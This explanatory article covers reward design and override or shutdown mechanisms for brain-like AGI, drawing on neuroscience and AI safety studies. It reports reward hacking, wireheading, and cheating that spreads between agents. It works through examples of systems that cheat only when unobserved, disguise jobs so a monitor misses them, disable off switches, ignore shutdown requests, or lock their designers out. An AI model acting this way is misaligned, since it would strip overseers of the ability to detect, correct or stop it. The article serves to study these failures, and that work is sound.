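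A more serious alternative is predictive processing, in which the brain's basic task is to predict its sensory input, and it acts to make its predictions come true. Byrnes agrees that the cortex gets most of its knowledge by predicting what it will sense, but he argues that prediction gives no basis for choosing between actions. Whether I predict that I will sing or that I will dance, I can make the prediction true by doing it. Defenders can answer that some predictions are innate, such as the prediction that the body will be at 37 degrees, and that the animal has to act to keep them true. But an innate prediction of warmth does much the same job as an innate signal that cold is bad, so the two sides then agree that the brain needs fixed standards and disagree mainly about the learning rule.

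### How other researchers have taken it up

Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, and in Asterisk he endorses Byrnes's version of this idea, though he calls it "far from validated in its details". He points to a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Hardwired teachers would need that sort of variety, unlike a general-purpose learner. But these regions also control breathing, hormones and body temperature, which might need many cell types even if the regions sent no training signals to the cortex.

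He also interprets birdsong as an example of a thought assessor, in which a learned comparison of the bird's song with its tutor's song feeds into a dopamine signal. Recordings from finches fit this account, but they don't show the hardwired circuit that the theory requires between the comparison and the dopamine neurons. Marblestone expects proper tests to need very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

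Mineault and colleagues, who include Marblestone and Anthony Zador, list eight ways neuroscience might help make AI safer. One is to work out the brain's reward functions and its "loss functions", the quantities that its learning reduces. Byrnes criticises Zador's 2019 paper on innate abilities for not considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely in how much they learn. The group's roadmap therefore allows for both fixed teachers and a cortex with a great deal of innate knowledge.

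They suggest combining three methods: training artificial networks on the tasks that brains perform, comparing species, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain an animal's behaviour. The salt experiment shows how hard the third method could be, because until the day of the injections, an observer could not have inferred from the rats' behaviour towards the lever that they could ever want salt.

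## What the evidence suggests for reward channels in brain-like AGI

The designers of a brain-like AGI would write its rewards and then have to predict what goals the system would learn. The brain suggests some ways to write those rewards, and it shows what can happen when a learner gets direct access to its own reward.

### Learners that exploit their teacher

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on a brief current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour when the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area deep in the forebrain. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for current. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour pressing for current that they starved.

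Electrical stimulation of the rats' brains did nothing for their bodies, but it trained them to press the lever as if pressing were useful. They could stimulate themselves only because an experimenter had built the lever. A system that can plan and knows how its designers train it might build its own way to trigger its reward signal.

AI researchers call it wireheading when a system tampers with its own reward signal. Reward hacking is a broader term for earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In a 2016 example, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race.

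Reward hacking can also change how a system behaves on other tasks. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported training language models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to cheat, and some also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar pattern in an open model. Jose and Stastny gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests, hinted at ways to cheat, and rewarded it for passing. Models that learned to cheat then behaved worse on tests unrelated to coding, such as one that gave them a chance to frame a colleague.

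Cheating can spread among AI agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test. They could pass that test only by breaking an explicit rule, but they could also stop and report the problem. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted.

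Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and that they can still learn the method from a cheat that was rejected.

These agents' connections never changed, so the experiment does not test whether a negative reward would have trained them to stop cheating. Not every model copied the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

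The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a set of local bugs, partly because large models can reason about how people evaluate them. That is a reason to look for structural changes to the reward channel instead of fixing one loophole at a time.

### Separate forecasts beside one overall reward

An AGI could learn from many narrow teaching signals, as the fly's mushroom body does. It would then predict pain, approval and other outcomes separately, as Byrnes's thought assessors do, and also estimate how good a plan is overall.

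Suppose an AGI is considering two ways to cut a hospital's costs. It adds the forecasts for savings and staff approval, then subtracts the forecast for patients' pain:

| Plan | Savings | Staff approval | Patients' pain | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiate with suppliers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Quietly give less pain relief | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A designer who saw only the last column couldn't tell the plans apart. A fixed rule that used the other columns could reject any plan that scored above 0.1 for pain. The designer could also change the weight on pain without retraining the forecasts, much as a new need for sodium changed how much the rats valued the salt lever before they had tasted salt again.

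The difficulty is in training the columns. A sensor can register sugar on a tongue, but no simple sensor registers another person's pain. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers three ways to give an AGI usable concepts of human emotions:

- The AGI has similar emotions of its own and learns to recognise them in people.
- The AGI learns by watching people, and programmers then find and label the relevant concepts inside it.
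- Programmers write the concepts by hand.

He leans towards the second. He doubts the third makes sense, because most of the work is connecting an emotion to everything else in the world, and the system has to learn those connections.

Even well-trained forecasts will have errors, and a planner that searches for high scores will tend to find plans that exploit those errors. Having several forecasts helps if a bad plan has to score well on all of them, but it helps less if they share the same errors. The staff in the example approve of the second plan only because they don't know about it.

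The rule for combining the forecasts matters too. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a deliberately simple example of an AI that scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and on whether humans will remain in control. If the AI averages the two scores and the paperclip score has no upper limit, enough paperclips will outweigh any loss of control. Requiring a minimum score for human control would prevent this, but the safeguard would then depend on how well the AI recognises human control in new situations.

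### Rewards that satiate

Food stops being rewarding once an animal has had enough, but the electrical stimulation in Olds and Milner's experiment bypassed the circuits that would normally have made the rat stop. A reward that satiates might therefore make an AGI less inclined to extremes. For example, an AGI that got no further reward after ten paperclips would have no reason to make vastly more.

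The usual objection is that limiting a reward does not limit the effort a system will make to be sure of getting it. An AGI that is rewarded for having ten paperclips, and is 99% sure it has them, can still gain by seizing a factory to become 99.9% sure. To prevent this, satiation would have to limit the system's effort as well as its reward.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a satiating reward resists tampering. A simulated agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned rewards for finishing and for reducing three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The needs grew over time, and the reward for reducing them was calculated with a version of the homeostatic formula. Because the needs produced reward only when they were reduced, the agent could gain no more than 0.75 from them in one episode, whatever it did.

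Some agents also had a button that reset all their needs to zero. The first press at the start of an episode gave the full reward of 0.75, and a second press straight afterwards gave none. The task was learned by 2 of the 80 agents with the button, compared with 71 of the 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 agents learned with the button and 20 of 20 learned without it.

The button should not have made the task less worthwhile. In the layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could press it once or twice, finish the task and earn a total reward of at least 1.46, about twice the most it could earn without finishing. The agents didn't discover this, and their behaviour stayed close to random, perhaps because pressing the button relieved the needs that the key and the door would otherwise have relieved, so the steps towards the goal no longer earned any reward. That can't be the whole explanation,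 because in one comparison 11 of 20 agents learned the task with no needs at all, but only 1 of 20 did with needs and a button.

A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored learning in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 hardly helped. So a modest obstacle can protect a reward channel if it is large enough. However, the experiments used only small worlds and a single learning algorithm. An AGI that planned ahead would be more likely to see that finishing the task yields more reward, but also more likely to find a way around the penalty.

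A related proposal is to make the AI averse to risk. In the exchange below Byrnes's 2026 post, a reader defends an idea from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, in which the value of wealth w levels off:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The constant α sets how quickly it does so. If α is 0.01 per dollar, $500 is worth 0.99 and the whole universe is worth 1. The AI should then prefer a certain $500 to an even chance of taking over the world, which is worth only 0.50.

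Byrnes objects that the same preference encourages flattery. Suppose people ask this AI how to prevent some other AI from causing a catastrophe, and pay $500 if they like the answer:

| What the AI does | Chance of success | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to take over | 50% | 0.50 |
| Gives honest but unwelcome advice | 80% | 0.79 |
| Gives pleasing but useless advice | 100% | 0.99 |

The AI is safe in that it doesn't rebel, but its advice is useless. The reader suggests rewarding it later, once people know whether the advice worked. That could help with many tasks, but not when bad advice would leave nobody alive to withhold the reward.

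### Rewards that judge only behaviour

Both the hospital's approval score and the payment for advice depend on what people can see. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible actions and the state of the world, not on what the system is thinking. Nearly all the rewards AI researchers use are behaviorist, including scores from models trained on human judgements.

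He argues that because designers can punish only the lies they detect, a penalty for lying is also a penalty for getting caught. The system can therefore learn either not to lie or not to get caught.

Suppose that breaking a rule earns 10 and getting caught costs 20, so that a detected violation is worth −10. Obeying earns 0. If supervisors catch 90% of violations, the results depend on whether the system can tell when they are watching:

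| What the system learns to do | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always obey | 0 |
| Always break the rule | −8 |
| Break the rule only when nobody will notice | +1 |

A system should learn to cheat selectively if it can tell which violations will be detected, and to obey if it can't. Raising the detection rate to 99% cuts the gain from selective cheating to 0.1 but doesn't eliminate it. Byrnes expects a capable system to learn this from small violations first and eventually generalise it to large ones, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

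One response is to set traps, offering the system fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. He thinks developers should do this to find problems, but that it won't produce good motives. A prisoner caught escaping several times learns which escapes don't work, but he still wants to be free. If a riot leaves the gate open and unguarded, he will probably escape.

Reinforcement learners already pick up exceptions to rules when these affect the reward. In *Pac-Man*, for example, touching a ghost is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. A learner might therefore settle on "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", even though "follow the rules" is simpler.

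The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees that this could happen but thinks Byrnes is too confident that it will. He argues that supervisors only have to be good enough that the system can't exploit their mistakes systematically, and that AI assistants could help them. He adds that training usually rewards results over a limited period, so a plot that takes years to succeed would get no reward. Byrnes answers that a planner can have goals that extend much further into the future than its training did, and gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a career plan for the next 30 years.

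In their coding experiments, Jose and Stastny trained some models with an extra line in the prompt stating that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models cheated too, but they scored about as well on the other tests of misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid's group had found the same, although another replication showed no benefit. Training rewarded the same behaviour with and without the extra line, so the reward evidently did not determine the motive by itself, which supports Byrnes's main premise. But the results also suggest that developers may be able to influence the motive while rewarding only behaviour, at least in models that have already learned from human writing what cheating usually means.

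### Rewards that depend on thoughts

People often refrain from harm that nobody would ever discover. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though no one would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering feels bad in itself. In his theory, that feeling is a real negative reward that occurs whether or not anyone is watching.

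He traces such feelings to two social drives. One makes it rewarding to think a friend is happy and painful to think a friend is suffering. The other makes it rewarding to think someone we admire thinks well of us. Even imagining this approval is slightly rewarding, so people come to feel pride in behaving well when alone.

The genome can't encode a rule about thoughts of distant aliens, so Byrnes needs to explain how a hardwired reward could respond to them. *Reward Function Design* gives the simpler example of a fixed visual circuit that can detect a large spider in view but not one that has crawled behind the sofa. The hidden spider is just as dangerous, but only the animal's learned beliefs indicate that it is there.

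Suppose an animal gets a reward of −1 whenever it sees a spider. If only the learned value function generalises, a hidden spider also seems bad at first, because the two situations are similar. But hiding the spider stops the punishment, so the animal gradually learns that a hidden spider is fine and that closing its eyes is a good way to deal with spiders.

Byrnes's solution is to put another predictor *before* the reward. This one learns from visible spiders to recognise the idea of a spider nearby, and its output can trigger the negative reward. In this example, the hidden spider starts with a value of −0.8, and the value function moves halfway towards the reward it receives each time:

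| Times the spider has been out of sight | Predictor only after the reward | Predictor before the reward as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.80 |

In the last column, the thought of the spider keeps producing a real reward of −0.8, so the value function has nothing to unlearn. Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward signal. He thinks compassion develops similarly. Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch train a predictor to recognise when a person is present, which then also responds when we think about someone who is absent.

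This works only if the earlier predictor doesn't learn from the spider's absence. Byrnes supposes that the predictor updates when the fixed detector fires and otherwise keeps its output. The experiments on hunger neurons in mice and second-order conditioning in flies partly support this idea. In both cases, a learned expectation produced a real teaching signal, but the brain kept checking the expectation against events.

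Designers might build something similar by reading an AGI's internal activity and rewarding or punishing the AGI for what it was thinking. They could then penalize it for *planning* to deceive, even if the deception would have succeeded.

A reader of Byrnes's 2025 post objected that a system could game this reward too, by learning to produce the internal signs of sincerity without being sincere. The designers would be testing the system's thoughts instead of its behaviour, but the test would still be imperfect. Byrnes partly agrees. He points out that curiosity is also a reward for what happens in the mind, and that it makes an AGI harder to align.

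The human version has loopholes too. By his own account, people decide whether to empathise with someone partly by which choice feels better, usually without noticing that they are deciding. When another person's suffering is painful to them, they can avoid that pain by helping or by not thinking about the suffering.

### How long to keep training desires

Temporal-difference learning keeps adjusting a system's desires to match its rewards. Since every practical reward has errors, prolonged training will eventually fit the desires to those errors too. If the reward includes positive feedback from humans, a powerful system might learn to force people to give that feedback. The obvious remedy is to stop training the system's desires while they are still good and let it keep learning facts.

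Some evidence suggests that limiting training helps. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of changes to a model's connections drifted further when the model was learning to exploit its reward. Keeping the changes close to the directions seen in clean training delayed the exploitation. A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that training on more varied tasks makes a system more likely to reason about the reward itself, because such reasoning is useful in every task.

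Byrnes nevertheless doubts that simply stopping early would work, because the system may learn a bad desire before the good one. People get annoyed when they find out that a system has misled them. "Don't get caught misleading people" is closely tied to that visible reaction, so the system may learn it before "don't mislead people", if it learns the second at all.

Too little training is also a problem, because the desires that survive then depend partly on accidents, such as which experiences came first. A person with a phobia may react to harmless garden spiders thousands of times without losing the fear, because predicting the fear response triggers it, and nothing corrects the prediction. This mechanism, which also keeps a hidden spider frightening, can therefore preserve mistakes.

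Concepts also change as an AGI learns. Suppose programmers find the concept of "human flourishing" inside an AGI and permanently make it a goal. The concept will acquire new associations, and it may come to cover things the programmers would have hated. An AGI without innate reactions couldn't consult them when it meets a strange new case, as people can. One critic replied that language models such as Claude already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from their training. Byrnes thinks these cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's opinions about it.

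A system might also stop its own training. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to start craving them, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. They are protecting their present desires from a reward that would change those desires, which seems wise to them. An AGI that did the same would be protecting its desires from its designers, which is good only if those desires are already right.

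To prepare a model for later training that rewarded cheating, Jose and Stastny first trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described this kind of cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model's answers seemed to reflect this belief, even when challenged. But after it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. In a separate test, documents that created a new association between cheating and certain ethical views did steer later learning as intended. So a system can give answers consistent with a belief whenever developers test for it, and the belief can still fail to guide what the system learns next, particularly if it has to override an older one.

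In 2025 Byrnes thought that pausing some updates helped to explain human kindness, but in his 2026 post he calls that link overstated, because pausing updates on its own produces things like phobias. It matters more that the reward responds to the right thing, in this case the belief that someone else is happy. He finds both pausing the updates and letting them continue unsatisfactory, but if forced to choose, he would mostly let them continue, as happens in people.

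### Doubts about any reward function

The critic who mentioned Claude also doubts that innate drives are the main source of human morality. For most of history, people with normal social instincts lived beside slaves and saw little wrong with slavery. Opposition spread through argument and culture, and people absorbed it until they, too, felt that slavery was wrong. If that is right, an AGI with perfect copies of our drives might still have the morals of an average slave owner unless it also learned from the right culture.

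The drives could fail in other ways. An AGI that cared only about people's happiness might put everyone on a permanent drug drip. One that cared only about their approval might brainwash them into admiring it. Byrnes hopes that the drives would restrain each other, and that pride in being honest and helpful would hold even when nobody could catch the AGI misbehaving. In humans, though, fear of exposure may support honesty more than we assume. Byrnes is also unsure how the drives would combine in a system far more powerful than the people around it.

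He says he has no great plan for controlling an AGI's motives. He currently favors an AGI that enjoys resolving its own confusion, takes pride in sharing what it finds, and advises people on how to deal with other dangerous AIs. He expects this to fail too, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

Byrnes's main reason for continuing is that some people turn out honest and kind, so at least one combination of innate drives and upbringing can produce such motives. Others with much the same drives turn out cruel. He suspects that part of the difference lies in how strong each drive is, and he plans to look for evidence in personality research. Nobody yet knows how strong each drive would need to be in an AGI.

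## What the evidence suggests for override channels in brain-like AGI

Nobody yet knows how to write a reward that reliably gives an AGI good motives, so its designers will also want a way to step in when it goes wrong. "Override" covers three ways of doing this. Designers can replace the system's current output, as a reflex does when it takes over a movement. They can replace the target a predictor learns from, which changes what it does next time. They can also stop the whole system.

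### Corrections that are also lessons

The air puff in eyeblink conditioning shuts the eyelid and trains the cerebellum, so it replaces both the learned predictor's output and its training target. Separate branches of the pathway produce these two effects, and Silva's group produced each effect without the other.

Byrnes's model of digestive enzymes ties the two together more tightly, because a single switch controls both. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* describes such overrides as a sporadic "injection of ground truth". This is a model, not an experimental result. The release of insulin before meals loosely fits the model, but nobody has shown that one switch controls both there.

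It makes sense for an animal to use the same signal to correct its behavior and to teach the predictor, because a reflex mostly has to step in when the predictor has failed, which is also when the predictor has something to learn.

### What an AGI might learn from being overridden

If overrides also train an AGI, it will tend to learn to make them rarer. It could do this by behaving well enough not to need them, as its designers want, or by continuing to misbehave in ways that don't trigger them.

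When a mouse blinks before an air puff, keeping air off the cornea prevents both the corrective signal and the harm, because the cornea detects the puff and is also the tissue that needs protecting. In an AGI, the monitor that triggers an override would rarely be the thing it is meant to protect, so the system could learn to prevent the signal without preventing the harm.

Suppose an AI runs jobs on a shared computer cluster. A monitor cuts off any job that it sees using too much memory, and each cut-off counts as a training error of 1. These are the results for 100 jobs:

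| Policy | Jobs over the limit | Jobs cut off | Total training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Keeps every job within the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disguises large jobs so that the monitor misses them | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The last two policies produce the same training signal, so a learning rule that depends only on overrides can't distinguish them. A larger penalty for each cut-off wouldn't help, because neither policy causes any. If large jobs also finish sooner and the AI earns a reward for speed, training will favour disguising them. To tell the policies apart, the designers would need information from another source, such as the cluster's total memory use.

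Simple learning algorithms already find policies of this kind. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes a small world where an agent chooses to do a task in a simulation or in reality. One time in ten, it ends up in the place it didn't choose. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort the task, for a reward of −3.

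An agent that chose reality and was always honest would average 1.8. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies, a method that tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that score well, produced an agent that was honest in the simulation and cheated in reality, for an average of 2.7. Training with the override had taught the agent to pass the supervisor's check, so the supervisor had no reason to intervene.

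In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested a simpler case. Their agent could tell whether a supervisor was present, and it lost 30 points for taking a short cut only when one was. Both algorithms they tried learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was away. One remedy they suggest is random inspection, so that the agent always has a reason to act as if someone were watching. That works only while the agent can't predict the inspections.

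### Hiding interruptions from the learner

Another approach is to keep the immediate effect of an override but prevent the system from learning from it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), use a warehouse robot to show why designers might want this. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets nothing. If each choice is a single job, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay in and sort, although its owners still want it to fetch boxes.

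Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When someone presses the button, a fixed safe policy takes control and the robot goes indoors, as if it had decided to. Whether this biases its learning depends on how it estimates the value of being outside:

- Q-learning uses the best action available there. That is fetching a box, so the estimate stays at 1 even if the robot had to come in.
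- Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the robot actually took. Half the time that was a forced retreat, so the estimate falls to 0.5.

Q-learning therefore keeps sending the robot outside, while Sarsa learns to avoid the interruption. To fix this, Sarsa only needs to learn from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one imposed on it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa eventually choose actions as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. They also proved a weaker version of this result for an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that every sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption.

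The proofs for the two practical algorithms need strong assumptions. The reward must be right for the task. The world must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. The agent must also keep exploring forever.

The button can't be fully reliable at first either, because constant interruption could stop the agent from exploring. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions has a pressed button fail with probability c/log t at step t, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows learning in the situations where people interrupt.

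Leike and colleagues tested the idea on a robot that had a 50% chance of being stopped in a corridor unless it took a detour to disable its off switch. An algorithm based on Q-learning did not learn to disable the switch, as the theory predicts, but another algorithm, A2C, did.

In a second test, Langlois and Everitt found a drawback to ignoring overrides. An agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. A learner that ignores changes to its actions can't distinguish a supervisor's intervention from damage to itself unless the designers treat the two differently.

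Such a learner also repeats its mistakes. In the world with the simulation, Q-learning kept trying to cheat in reality and the supervisor stopped it each time, so its average reward was about −2.6. Langlois and Everitt argue that this may still be the best result they saw, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward. Hiding the interruption from the learner makes sense in the warehouse, where the robot is not at fault for the rain. If a robot was about to hit someone, its designers would want it to learn from the incident, but they could teach it separately after reviewing what happened.

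Even if learning is turned off during an interruption, the agent can still lose the reward it would have earned in that time, as Riedl and Harrison (2017) point out in *Enter the Matrix*. They propose moving the interrupted agent into a simulated world where it seems to keep earning reward. With a capable AGI, the designers would have to maintain that illusion even though the system might know about the technique.

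The proof has a more basic limit for an AGI because, as Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation*, the 2016 method requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. A planner could learn about its off switch by reading about it, without anyone pressing it. It would still know about interruptions even if they were hidden from the rule that updates its values.

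### Stopping the whole system

Rewards for shutting down are hard to set correctly. Hudson gives the example of an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. If refusing reduces its reward, the agent has a reason to disable the request beforehand. If accepting earns a bonus, it has a reason to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a proof that, in a class of environments where agents can rewrite their own reward, maximising a single reward can't satisfy all five standard criteria for accepting correction.

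Agents may not always need to be indifferent to a stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe arguably should encourage one. Orseau and Armstrong left open the question of scheduled stops, such as an hour at 2 a.m. every night. An agent needs to know about these so that it can leave its work in a safe state beforehand.

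Current AI agents usually, but not always, stop when asked. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and gave seven language models a tool for checking whether each request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in conversations with real developers. In those conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine.

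Some of the reasons the models gave were mundane. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was nearly gone, it treated the order as a reason to finish quickly. These replies may not reveal what caused the behaviour, and they are weak evidence of any drive for self-preservation, but the models still kept working.

An override channel has to be hard to forge as well as hard to ignore. In an earlier version of the test, which had no way to check requests, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop 23% of the time on the command-line tasks, compared with 0% when it could check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 4% of the time in the earlier version, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in files, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

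All these requests depended on the model's cooperation, whereas the blink reflex works regardless of what the cerebellum is doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends controls closer to the reflex, which operate outside the agent's reasoning and range from slowing it down to terminating it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for regulation and adds limits on what a system may do before anyone needs to stop it. This approach seems right for present systems, but an external control is still part of the world, and a capable planner could try to get around it.

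### Why a changed reward acts late

In a brain-like AGI, the learned value function judges a plan before the system acts, and the reward comes afterwards. If designers discover a bad desire and change the reward to correct it, the system can therefore still act on that desire before the new reward has any effect.

Suppose the value function rates a plan to copy the system onto the internet at +5, and the designers change the reward for doing so to −100. The rating stays at +5 until the system experiences the new reward, so the system carries out the plan and receives −100. If the value function moves halfway towards each reward, the rating then falls to −47.5, which is low enough to prevent a second attempt, but the first copy has already escaped. *Reward Function Design* makes the same point about plans to edit the reward function.

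Punishing harmless imitations of the plan beforehand would have the same weakness as the traps Byrnes discusses, because the system might learn to avoid only the imitations.

In Byrnes's example, people who avoid addictive drugs never experience the reward that could change their desires. People who are already addicted can alter the reward by taking disulfiram, for instance, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. An AGI that expected a new reward to change its desires could similarly avoid the experiences that would deliver that reward, or tamper with the reward itself.

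### Changing desires at once

Some desires can change without new experience, as the rats' desire for salt did. In people, nausea can make even the thought of cake unpleasant. Byrnes proposes giving designers similar control over an AGI. A fixed formula would weight the AGI's separate forecasts about each plan, and designers could change those weights at any time.

Suppose an AGI forecasts how much work each plan will finish and how far its operators would consent. The weight on work is always 1, and the designers raise the weight on consent from 0.2 to 2:

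| Plan | Work | Consent | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on overnight without asking | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Pause and ask | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 2.30 |

The preferred plan changes immediately, with no retraining. Byrnes compares this to steering a car, where the wheels have to respond at once. He isn't sure how designers should use this kind of control, partly because it is much harder to tell what an AGI is trying to do than it is for a driver to see the road.

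The main objection is that the system may anticipate the change. Until the designers act, it judges every plan by its old weights, including a plan to lock them out. Suppose it expects to finish 9 units of work with a consent score of 0 if it locks them out, and 5 units with a consent score of 9 if it lets them in. By the old weights, locking them out is worth 9.0 and letting them in is worth 6.8.

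One of Byrnes's readers considered whether an AGI might know about such a change without caring, much as Byrnes, who has never tried cocaine, knows it would cause intense feelings but is mostly unmoved by the idea. The reader rejected this comparison. An AI playing a video game doesn't need to have been killed by a particular enemy to avoid it, because it wants to win and can see that dying would prevent that. Similarly, an AGI that wanted some outcome could see that new weights would make the outcome less likely. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with goals of this kind would want control of the mechanism. It might welcome changes that served its present goals, so its cooperation with small adjustments would be poor evidence that it would accept a large one.

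One response is to give the AGI a desire about how events unfold, not only how they end. *Reward Function Design* distinguishes wanting humans to *remain* in control from wanting them to end up in control. An AGI with only the second desire could take over now and hand back power later.

Hudson instead proposes changing how the system scores its options. The system can freely refuse any update, including a shutdown. Its reward for each action is what it would have expected to achieve if it had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It receives this reward as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to anything later, so it loses nothing by accepting an update.

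In Hudson's example, the agent can go straight to its target or first press a button that prevents shutdown requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 2, the direct route carries a 50% chance of a request, and the bonus is 0.1:

| Action | Original value | Hudson's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
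| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and accepting any request. Hudson reports that the method worked in small simulated worlds, and that a version written into prompts made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. The method does not discourage ways of blocking updates that lose the agent no reward, so designers would have to make sure that every way of blocking them does. In a brain-like AGI, the method would still only provide a reward, which the value function would have to learn accurately before the system found a chance to lock its designers out.

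## Where the comparison between brain and machine breaks

In most respects, a mouse learning to blink has an easier problem than AGI designers do. Its cornea detects every mistake, the correct response is always to close the eye, and the mouse can't tamper with its own inferior olive. Designers have some advantages that evolution lacked, most importantly that they can copy a system and look inside it. How much those advantages help depends on the kind of AI, and today's language models differ from brains in other ways too.

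### No sensor for intentions

The genome can build a detector for air on the cornea or low blood sugar, but nobody can build one for what people mean by an instruction. Designers therefore have to measure something that usually correlates with it. For example, if someone tells an AI assistant to clear an inbox by Friday, a program can count the unread messages, but the count reaches zero whether the assistant answers them all or deletes them.

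This makes the engineering harder, except where an automatic check covers nearly everything people want. A mathematical proof checker does this if people have stated the theorem correctly.

The genome can't always specify the right answer, and AI designers face a similar problem. A finch gets around this by comparing its song with its memory of a tutor's. Designers could likewise train a model of human judgement and use it as the teacher, but the system would then learn that model's mistakes too, much as barn owls learned to misplace sounds when prisms shifted their view.

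### Fast reflexes and long plans

Silva's mice received 90 puffs of air in a session of less than half an hour, each 300 milliseconds after the light. If an AGI ran projects that took a year each, its designers would need 90 projects to get as many results. The blink circuit also has to get only one movement right, whereas after a bad project the designers would have to guess which of thousands of decisions had caused the result and what the system should have done instead.

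Brains can learn over longer delays, as mice do when they avoid a flavour they tasted half an hour before an illness. But the genome narrows the possible causes in that case, because illness mostly trains aversions to tastes, and few tastes on a given day are new. The outcome of a year-long plan has no similarly short list of possible causes. The temporal-difference rule could use intermediate forecasts to learn over such a delay, but the learner itself produces those forecasts.

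This difference also makes the problem harder and limits how much the best neuroscience can help. The evidence that climbing fibres carry teaching signals is strong, but it concerns simple outputs with quick corrections. Designers can get faster feedback by having people judge plans in advance, but this also rewards plans that merely look good.

### Evolution could afford to fail

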